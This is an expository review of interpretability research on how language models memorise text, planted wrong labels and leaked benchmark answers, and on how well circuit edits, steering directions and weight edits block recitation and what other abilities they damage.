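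This shows that a disturbance of that size breaks the model, but the real disturbance may have been much smaller. If $v$ is 1 and a typical real shift is 0.1, the random shifts are five times as large on average. A fairer control would apply the real shifts to randomly chosen neurons. If this also turned memorised answers into computed ones, the choice of neurons would matter much less than it appears.

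### Transfer between two kinds of fact

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses stricter controls on a related problem. Its prompts contradict a memorised common fact, such as that grass is green, either with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. Models follow the prompt more often when it sounds authoritative.

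The researchers found a direction in the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B that separates authoritative prompts from doubtful ones. They swapped the values along that direction between matched prompts and measured how much of the difference in the model's answers this reproduced. Their score adds the effects of swapping both ways, so reproducing the full difference each way would score 200%.

A direction learned from questions about what objects are made of scored 57.4% on such questions. On the same questions, a direction learned from colour questions scored 8.5%, and the best of eight matched control directions scored 4.3%. On colour questions, the colour direction scored 73.6% and the materials direction scored 21.4%. Most of the effect was lost when a direction was applied to the other task, even though the two tasks have the same prompt structure and one-word answers, which makes them much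 more alike than addition and a logic puzzle.

The values transferred much better than the directions. Inserting values from colour prompts along the materials direction gave a score of 68.4%. So the model may represent authority on a similar scale in both tasks but along different directions. If so, a developer could reuse the general method on a new type of task but would have to find the direction again.

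### Wrong answers built on the right computation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give a reason to expect that a model will fall back on the computed answer when recall fails. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, with wrong sums in 5% of the training examples. They trained others on two-step questions, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with random names replacing 5% of the answers. In both tasks, the memorised item is a false answer to one specific question. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all of these errors and answered nearly all new questions correctly.

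The addition model first learned to add, giving the correct sum even for examples whose training label was wrong. It later memorised the wrong labels but continued to compute the correct sum. The researchers converted the running state after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. One layer before the end, the correct first digit was the top prediction for about 50% of the mislabelled sums, and the memorised digit for about 10%, which is roughly chance. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

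The results on two-step questions show that recalling a memorised answer depends on the computation used to work out the correct one. To answer the question about Adam, a model has to identify the mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. When Du and colleagues removed the detectable trace of Drew from the internal state, the model became worse at giving the memorised false answer, even though a model that had simply memorised an answer to the whole question would not need to identify Drew. Its ability to answer new questions correctly declined more.

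In both tasks, the circuit for memorised answers overlapped heavily with the circuit for correct ones and often contained all of it, so disabling the shared part would also damage reasoning. Disabling attention heads one or two at a time had a similar problem. In the two-step task, every important head mattered more for new questions than for memorised ones. In the addition task, the heads that read the leading digits also mattered more for new sums, while those that read the second digits mattered more for memorised ones.

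These results suggest that transfer between types of task should be poor, because the addition model attaches a memorised sum to its processing of digits, while the other model attaches a memorised name to the people in the question. The two tasks had separately trained models, so an exchange like the one in Llama could not be tested.

Replacing a model's MLP values with those from a checkpoint saved before memorisation sharply reduced its recall of memorised wrong sums, and its accuracy on new sums was 100%. In one case, the model had memorised 6108 instead of 7564 as the answer to 3536 + 4028. One neuron in an MLP block normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. Its value for this sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, although its general pattern remained.

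This works because the model memorised all the errors late in training, so one checkpoint could supply the earlier values. But a large model memorises different texts throughout its training, so a checkpoint from before it memorised any of them would lack the model's full abilities.

Recited text also differs from a false sum when recall fails. The model can still give the correct sum, because it has learned the rule that the false one breaks, but it has no such rule for working out the next line of a song. Both may rely on general mechanisms, as Huang, Yang and Potts also proposed for recited passages, and some weight edits aimed at recitation do reduce models' accuracy in arithmetic.

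### Planted labels in twelve classification tasks

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) compared 12 text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They gave 15% of the training examples in each task a wrong label, then fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including GPT-Neo-125m, until the models had memorised these labels. Each memorised example is an exception to a pattern, like the photograph of a cat labelled "dog".

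To locate the memorised labels, they replaced layers of the model with the corresponding layers from an otherwise identical model trained on the correct labels. Replacing a single layer usually reversed less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in detail, reversing it completely required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Blocking memorisation in only one or two layers would therefore have left most of the wrong labels in place.

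The layers that mattered depended on the task. Early layers mattered most overall, especially for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Deeper layers mattered more for some other tasks, such as sorting text by topic. The order of the tasks was similar across the four models (an average rank correlation of 0.85). The better a model handled new examples of a task, the deeper the layers in which it tended to memorise wrong labels.

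Replacing the bottom six layers did keep the model from moving mislabelled examples to their wrong class in all 12 tasks, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. Dankers and Titov explain that the model shifts each example towards the wrong class gradually, starting in the first layers, so an early intervention has less to undo. But replacing the bottom layers changes half the network and requires a separate twin model, trained on correct labels, for each task.

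Huang, Fu and colleagues found the clearest differences between memorised and computed answers in later layers, but the layers where a difference is easiest to detect need not be the ones that cause it. Dankers and Titov tested this by confining memorisation to two known layers. Replacing or retraining layers almost always identified one of the two, while methods based on gradients or on classifying internal states did so slightly more than 60% of the time.

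They also caution that models may store facts and long verbatim strings differently from wrong labels. Their results are good evidence that where a model memorises can vary by task, even when it always memorises the same kind of item.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

If a model had one internal control for relying on memory, the location of each memorised item would matter less. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argue that such a control exists. They collected questions that mostly require reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that mostly require recall, such as the capital of a country. For a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, they asked GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question needed. They then computed

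$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the model's average internal state at the end of a question of that kind. Adding a positive multiple of $r$ while the model answers pushes it towards reasoning, and a negative multiple pushes it towards recall.

In all four models tested, one direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects and in several languages, including English and Chinese. Pushing the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and left it unchanged in the other two. The largest gain was on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma2-9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. On maths questions in various languages, Llama3-8B gained 6.1 points and Mistral-7B gained none.

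This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem. The two collections used to find $r$ appear to draw on all six test datasets, so the test did not include an unseen dataset. The researchers also tuned the strength of the push, and the published results don't include a random direction for comparison. In a separate test, they took 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose internal states fell on the unexpected side of the direction. Pushing the states to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could not have fallen below 0%, and a random push might also have corrected some answers.

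Separating two kinds of question is also easier than controlling how a model answers them. Shih and colleagues applied an authority direction learned from facts about states to facts about countries, and vice versa. The direction identified authoritative prompts almost perfectly in both cases, but swapping values along it in any single layer had almost no effect on the answers.

The memorised items in the recall datasets are facts, and Hong and colleagues define memorisation in reasoning tasks as doing worse when a familiar question changes. This differs from reproducing a text. Their most relevant test compares GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 of those problems and creates 50 versions of each with different numbers. Pushing the models towards recall reduced accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and a mild push slightly improved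 accuracy on the originals. They infer that the models had memorised some of GSM8K.

That reading is plausible, but it concerns what happens when the model reasons less. Showing that the intervention blocks memorisation would require evidence that pushing the model towards reasoning stops it from using memorised answers, which accuracy alone can't provide. It would be more informative to test whether the model can still complete a GSM8K question from its first half while being pushed towards reasoning.

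### Benchmark questions that leaked into training

A model may have memorised both the wording and the solution of a leaked benchmark question, so this case falls between planted answers and recited text. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) created a leak by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on half of the GSM8K test questions. They looked for neurons that behaved differently in models with and without the leak, and kept about 5,000 whose replacement lowered the inflated scores without changing the scores of models without the leak. While a model answered, they replaced the values of these neurons with those from the original model, before any fine-tuning.

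| What LLaMA2-7B was fine-tuned on | GSM8K score before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K test questions, five times each | 80.0 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K test questions, once each | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| General instructions | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| A different maths benchmark | 19.5 | 19.0 |

The patch removed most of the inflated score. It also took 6.5 points from the model that had trained legitimately, on GSM8K's official training questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute that loss to the model's familiarity with the format. Their explanation is supported by another maths test, on which this model scored 7.9 points above the original model. After patching, it still scored 10 points above the original on GSM8K, so the patch doesn't seem to have removed real skill.

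The method also preserved other abilities, with no significant change in scores on MMLU, a general exam, or MAWPS, another set of maths problems. But it requires a copy of the model from before the leak. Outsiders often don't have one, and if the questions leaked during pretraining, an earlier copy with comparable skills may not exist.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a leak of that kind. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic check accepts. With this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on several maths benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced lasting gains, while random and incorrect ones did not. The improvement on the old benchmarks therefore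 seems to come from answers that the model had already memorised and that training made easier to retrieve.

Yan and colleagues focused on questions that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which they treated as leaked. They traced retrieval to the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 20 and restored those blocks' earlier weights. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 88% to 72% on the MinervaMath benchmark.

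Before reinforcement learning, the model had scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions and 50% on the same MinervaMath questions, which is strangely high for questions it was supposed to have got wrong. Restoring the three layers therefore undid 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, but left whatever the model could already recall.

The evidence that intervening on these layers spares uncontaminated benchmarks is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated comparison, accuracy on questions that went from wrong to right during training stayed at 70% under every intervention. But the appendix reports that questions the model answered correctly both before and after training were more sensitive to the interventions. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. It could also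 mean that the layers contribute to ordinary problem solving, and that damage to them would show up on questions the model reliably solves.

They also scaled ten neurons per layer up or down. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8, and had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark. These effects are small. The method also tends to select neurons that make the words of the correct answer more likely, so weakening them could lower accuracy whether the model had memorised the answer or computed it.

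The most practical version adds a detector that estimates from layer 19 whether the model is retrieving a leaked answer. The intervention halves the values of 50 neurons only when the detector gives a high score.

| Benchmark | Questions where the detector triggered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, leaked questions | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
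| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

Scores on clean questions stayed almost the same because the detector almost never triggered the intervention on them. That is good evidence for the detector but little evidence about the neurons. On the leaked questions, the model lost 19 correct answers, so it still answered about three quarters of the 79 flagged questions correctly. Running the intervention on every LiveMathBench question, without the detector, would show whether halving those 50 neurons also impairs reasoning.

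The mechanism may not be in the same layers in other models either. In Qwen3-8B, which shows signs of the same contamination, the sharpest changes in the MLP blocks came at layer 33 instead of layers 21 and 22. Patching also did not reproduce the middle-layer pattern that had implicated layers 18 to 20, so researchers would need to locate the mechanism separately even in a closely related model.

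## What else is damaged when memorisation is blocked

An intervention that stops a model from reciting Wikipedia, code and email may have disabled something that all recitation depends on, or something that every task depends on, which would damage the model's other abilities too. The number of recited passages falls in both cases, so researchers have to test those other abilities to tell which happened.

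A good test disables the circuit for each of two tasks in turn and measures the effect on the other task. Suppose a researcher has found one circuit for recitation and another for arithmetic. Disabling the recitation circuit shows how much blocking recitation damages arithmetic. Disabling the arithmetic circuit shows whether recitation depends specifically on its own circuit, or whether removing any important part of the model would block it as well. A comparison with randomly chosen parts can't show this, because disabling parts that every task needs would also harm recitation more than disabling random parts.

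### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this kind of comparison on six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", picking the right name in a sentence about two people, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

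For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored the parts of the model with EAP-IG, the attribution method that Lasy and colleagues used, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this list for at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Their specificity gap for a task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

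Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, when the circuit for task $B$ is disabled. If addition loses 90 points without its own circuit and an average of 60 without each of the other five, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that disabling a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy about as much as disabling another task's circuit does, on average.

They also measured consistency, the share of one example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. They ran all of these analyses on components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and again on the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. To check that the results didn't depend on EAP-IG, they repeated the analyses with relevance patching, which calculates the gradients by different rules.

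| Parts of the model | Attribution method | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation | Consistency (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Components | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The component-level circuits were stable from one example to the next, but those found with EAP-IG were not at all specific to their tasks. The neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but few of the neurons that mattered for one example mattered for most of the others.

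The near-zero gap is partly a result of how much Li and Subramani removed. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuit for addition contained 24 of them and no attention heads. A model is unlikely to do anything well without 24 of its 26 MLP blocks, and circuits of this kind can hardly avoid overlapping. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and for picking names were identical. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. (They also compared each circuit with a random set that was supposed to have the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. For addition in Gemma 2 2B this can't have been an exact match, since only two MLP blocks were left outside the circuit.)

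The neuron-level circuits were far smaller, which may explain some of their greater specificity. In Gemma 2 2B they averaged 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons, just under 1%. When Li and Subramani built them from the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap with EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

The low consistency of the neuron-level circuits may have a parallel in recitation. Disabling the neuron-level circuit for picking names left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's internal states. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across the sentences again left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each sentence's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while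 the features that select the name differ between sentences. A circuit averaged over many athletes' biographies could likewise keep the parts that encode the format and lose the parts that supply each athlete's details.

### Why overlap doesn't prove a shared algorithm

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23, or about 37% of components shared at equal size.

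The choice of method affected the list more than the choice of task did, which makes it harder to read a circuit as a description of how a model does a task. It also means that another attribution method might have led Lasy and colleagues to a different set of edges, perhaps with different side effects.

Earlier work had treated overlap between the components used for different tasks as a sign that a model reuses an algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if a text introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Matthew". In the other, the model had to give the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered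 for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from earlier in the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in how the copying heads find the right word. A few heads steer them away from the repeated name in the names task, while other heads steer them towards the object in the question in the colours task.

The overlap alone doesn't show that the tasks share this procedure, because two tasks can both need a component that does something basic, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious procedure in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at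 the start of the text, as heads often do when they add nothing useful to the computation.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick have a better case than the 78% figure suggests. They compared only the attention heads used in the two tasks, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits couldn't inflate the overlap. They also examined a task with a different procedure, where the model must give a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. Only 4 of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the circuit for colours, and only 3 were in the one for names.

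Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and the heads that steer attention away from wrong names were active but unfocused. The researchers made three of these heads, and a fourth that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours, so this gain isn't very surprising. It is more informative that the copying heads in later layers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

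A similar experiment would strengthen the case that a model has a shared mechanism for memorised text. Researchers could work out what an attention head does when the model recites song lyrics, predict how changing that head would affect later heads when the model recites code, and then test the prediction. A correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than an overlap between the heads that are important for lyrics and those that are important for code.

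### What carries over to recitation

In all six tasks the model gives a short answer, and none involves recitation. Li and Subramani point out that results might differ for tasks requiring longer text and for larger models.

Their results apply most directly to interventions that remove whole heads or MLP blocks. Lasy and colleagues patched at most a few hundred edges, which is a much smaller disturbance. Two circuits can share most of their components but connect them differently, so low specificity in components doesn't imply low specificity in edges. Noising their 141-edge circuit while the model does arithmetic would be a more direct test.

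The specificity gap could be misleading for recitation. It compares how much disabling different circuits harms one task, whereas a developer mostly needs to know how much disabling one circuit harms different tasks. Exact recitation is fragile, so disabling almost any important circuit might stop it. Suppose disabling the recitation circuit cuts recitation by 90 points and arithmetic by 2, while disabling the arithmetic circuit cuts recitation by 85. If arithmetic is the only other task, the gap for recitation is just 5 points, even though disabling the recitation circuit does almost no harm to arithmetic.

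### An edit that keeps what many texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2025) tried to identify the parts of a model's weights that the model uses for many texts, and deleted the rest. This method doesn't look for memorisation circuits.

The method depends on the curvature of the loss. The loss on a text is sharply curved in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the model much worse at predicting the text. Earlier research had found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact match.

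To remove memorised text, Merullo and colleagues deleted the directions that were flat on average and kept those with high average curvature. Each memorised passage is sensitive to its own directions, which look flat when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage and zero for the other 999,999 texts in a sample. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 1, but if it has that curvature for every text, its average is also 1.

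To find the directions, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP block, they recorded the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to the outputs, then computed two averages:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical inputs point along $v_j$. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the output, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change along $u_i$. The matrix can then be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction:

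$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

The average curvature for each piece is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, an approximation known as K-FAC. The researchers ranked the pieces by this product, kept pieces from the top down until they accounted for at least 60% of the total, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the others. For example, if four pieces had average curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5, they would keep the first two, because the first accounts for only 50% of the total.

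The researchers applied this intervention to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. Calculating the directions doesn't require any examples of memorised text, but the researchers did need them to choose the layers, because they tried various combinations and checked which ones reduced recitation.

### How well the edit transfers to other passages

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to delete by raising the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), which introduced BalancedSubnet, found that deleting individual weights reduced memorisation much more than deleting whole neurons, although both approaches could preserve perplexity. That is consistent with memorised passages sharing neurons with each other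 and with ordinary text.

For the comparison on OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 memorised passages from the web text the model was trained on, after removing near-duplicates. They used half of the passages to train BalancedSubnet and to tune their own edit. They then tested both methods on the other half and on historical quotations, which they had not used for either method. A third method, truncation, deletes the pieces of a matrix with the smallest singular values. These values depend only on the weights, so truncation requires no text.

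| Model | Edit | Web passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | Truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
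| | Truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

BalancedSubnet stopped the 7B model from reciting 94% of the new web passages it was tested on, so it must have changed something that many web passages have in common. This makes the result useful evidence about shared weights. *Don't Forget!* does not include a test on new passages.

BalancedSubnet may stop the model from reciting memorised text without removing the mechanism that recalls it. After the edit, the model often continued a memorised prompt with nonsense such as "measure measure measure". It sometimes did this with ordinary prompts too, completing "The opposite of up is" with "down" followed by the same nonsense. The edit may have made the model produce nonsense whenever a prompt resembles memorised web text.

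The quotations test whether the edits transfer to another kind of text, but they are also easier to recite, because the model had to produce only the last 8 tokens of a quotation, against 48 tokens of a web passage. If errors were independent, a model that recited 6% of the 48-token passages would recite about 63% of 8-token ones, even if the edit worked equally well on both. BalancedSubnet's errors clearly aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Comparing the two edits on the quotations is therefore safer than comparing results on quotations with results on web passages. The curvature edit evidently transfers better, since on the 7B model it left 16.1% of the quotations intact while BalancedSubnet left 60.0%, at similar perplexity.

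The curvature edit's advantage in perplexity is less general than the paper's summary suggests. It left the 7B model with lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet did, but the 1B model with higher perplexity. Even on the 7B model, BalancedSubnet changed the ranking of the most likely next tokens less, scoring 0.97 against 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no change.

Truncation also did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model. Much of the effect there may therefore come from removing minor parts of the weights in general, rather than from measuring curvature. However, the curvature edit clearly outperformed truncation on quotations in the 1B model, and the researchers noticed occasional incoherent text after truncation.

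### Losses in arithmetic and factual recall

The 20% rise in perplexity gives little idea of which abilities suffered. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7B model on a wide range of tasks, and the results varied greatly from task to task.

| Task | No edit | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
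| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Logical expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Judging whether sentences about sport are plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
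| Sorting words alphabetically | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

The curvature edit did the most harm to arithmetic and to recalling facts from memory. It had little effect when the prompt supplied the facts, and the model improved at logical expressions. BalancedSubnet did less harm to arithmetic and factual recall but badly damaged several other abilities, including judging sentences about sport and sorting words.

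The damage can be limited to arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed.

Among facts, the edit mostly damaged rare ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed little. The trend is approximate because the researchers ordered the types of fact by a measure related to frequency in the training data of an earlier OLMo model. We would expect this damage from the averaging argument, because a direction that few texts depend on looks flat on average, and the edit deletes it whether it holds a memorised paragraph or a rare fact.

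A block on memorisation can transfer widely even if memorised passages share no mechanism and the block spares the machinery that every task needs. The curvature edit may delete thousands of narrow mechanisms, some used for reciting passages, others for recalling rare facts or doing exact calculations. This would explain both its good transfer to quotations and its uneven damage.

It isn't clear why blocking memorisation also damages arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may compute them with precise mechanisms that other tasks don't use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They found that arithmetic problems activate the flat directions more than ordinary text does, and that open-book questions activate them much less than memorised text does. This shows that the model uses those directions, but not what it uses them for.

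The edit worked better in their experiment on images. They trained a classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabelled photographs and the correct label for 10.5%. Afterwards, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The researchers wanted to remove narrow exceptions from the classifier, but a language model also has narrow knowledge that its users want it to keep.

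These results make other reports of harmless interventions less reassuring. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* measured damage by perplexity on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA and accuracy on LAMBADA. Neither dataset tests arithmetic, and average perplexity could easily hide a loss of rare facts.

### Bypassing attention in later layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, report a way to block memorisation that seems to do very little other damage. They made every attention head in a chosen layer attend only to the current token, so the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens. This disturbs the running state less than setting the attention output to zero, which made the models produce gibberish.

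They tried bypassing attention in each layer of six models from the GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. For each family, they used 15,000 training sequences, and models of every size could recite more than 90% of them. Bypassing attention in an early layer stopped nearly all recitation, but it also reduced benchmark scores to the level of guessing. In many of the later layers, particularly the last quarter, it reduced recitation considerably with little effect on the benchmarks.

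The effect was weaker in larger models. Bypassing a quarter of the layers at once brought exact recitation close to zero in all six models. Bypassing the last quarter reduced benchmark scores the least. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, and that some layers contribute almost nothing to reasoning.

They support this with a mathematical bound on how much the bypass can change the output of one layer:

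$$\lVert v_{\text{bypass}}-v\rVert\le(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\text{error}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the last token's attention that already goes to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its state and that of an earlier token, and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the strength of the MLP block, which they approximate as linear. If the token already attends almost entirely to itself, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the bypass changes little. Later layers can amplify a change made in an early layer.

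This is a reasonable explanation of why early interventions do more damage, although an upper bound on the change doesn't show how large it is. But the argument isn't specific to memorised text and would apply equally to any small disturbance in a late layer.

A small disturbance might be enough to spoil most recitations while hardly affecting multiple-choice scores. Three of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to rank the right option above a few others, but a Pythia model has to get 32 tokens right in a row to count as reciting a passage.

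Menta and colleagues found that bypassing attention in the first layer sometimes left a model with a high benchmark score even though it could no longer write a coherent sentence, so a high score on some of these benchmarks does not rule out serious damage. They also found that scores fell more on LAMBADA, where the model produces a word from a long passage, and on HellaSwag, where it chooses an ending for a story, than on two tests of everyday and scientific reasoning.

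As a control, researchers could record how the original model continues thousands of ordinary prompts for 32 tokens, then check how often the edited model writes exactly the same thing. The top token usually has a much larger lead over the alternatives in memorised text, so a general disturbance should change ordinary continuations more often than memorised ones. If the bypass changed memorised continuations more often instead, that would be good evidence that attention in the later layers has a special role in recitation.

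### Isolating memorised text during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that after normal training, removing memorised text unavoidably does some damage, because a model memorises natural text with the same machinery it uses for language in general. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second dataset, the repeated material was strings of random tokens attached to stories. They used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and deleted those neurons.

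Deleting neurons harmed the models' general language ability more when the memorised text was natural. One method removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the stories. Tests that plant random strings in the training data may therefore underestimate how hard it is to remove the kind of text that people usually want to protect. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified linear network, training favours storing a memorised sequence in directions already used for ordinary text rather than in separate ones.

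Ghosal and colleagues tried reserving some neurons for memorised text and letting repeated passages update only those, but this failed in two ways. The model learned language less well, because the repeated passages no longer updated most of its neurons. Deleting the reserved neurons afterwards also made the model worse on new text, because they had been active throughout training and the other neurons had come to depend on them.

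Their own method, memorisation sinks, lets every passage update the shared neurons. In the small models, 70% of the neurons in each MLP block were shared and 30% were sinks. Each passage had an identifier that switched on 30% of the sinks, the same ones every time that passage appeared. After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks.

The method relies on how models forget. In normal training, a model learns a repeated passage a little each time it appears, then partly forgets it while training on other text, so each repetition trains the passage into the whole network again. A passage's sinks are switched off for most other text, so they forget less. Once they predict the passage well, the shared neurons have little error left to correct. The sinks are also inactive often enough that the shared neurons don't come to depend on them.

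A normally trained model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. When a model was trained with sinks and the sinks were then deleted, its loss on those stories rose to about two thirds of that of a model trained without the repetition. Its loss on new stories was about the same as the normally trained model's. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the models did at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

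This is a promising answer to the problem of entanglement, but the isolation is incomplete, since the shared neurons still predict the repeated stories better than they should. The researchers measured average loss, not the number of passages the models could recite, and an average could hide a few passages that survive in full. They also didn't test arithmetic or factual recall. A fact that appears in only one repeated document would presumably be stored in the sinks with the rest of the document, and be lost when they are removed.

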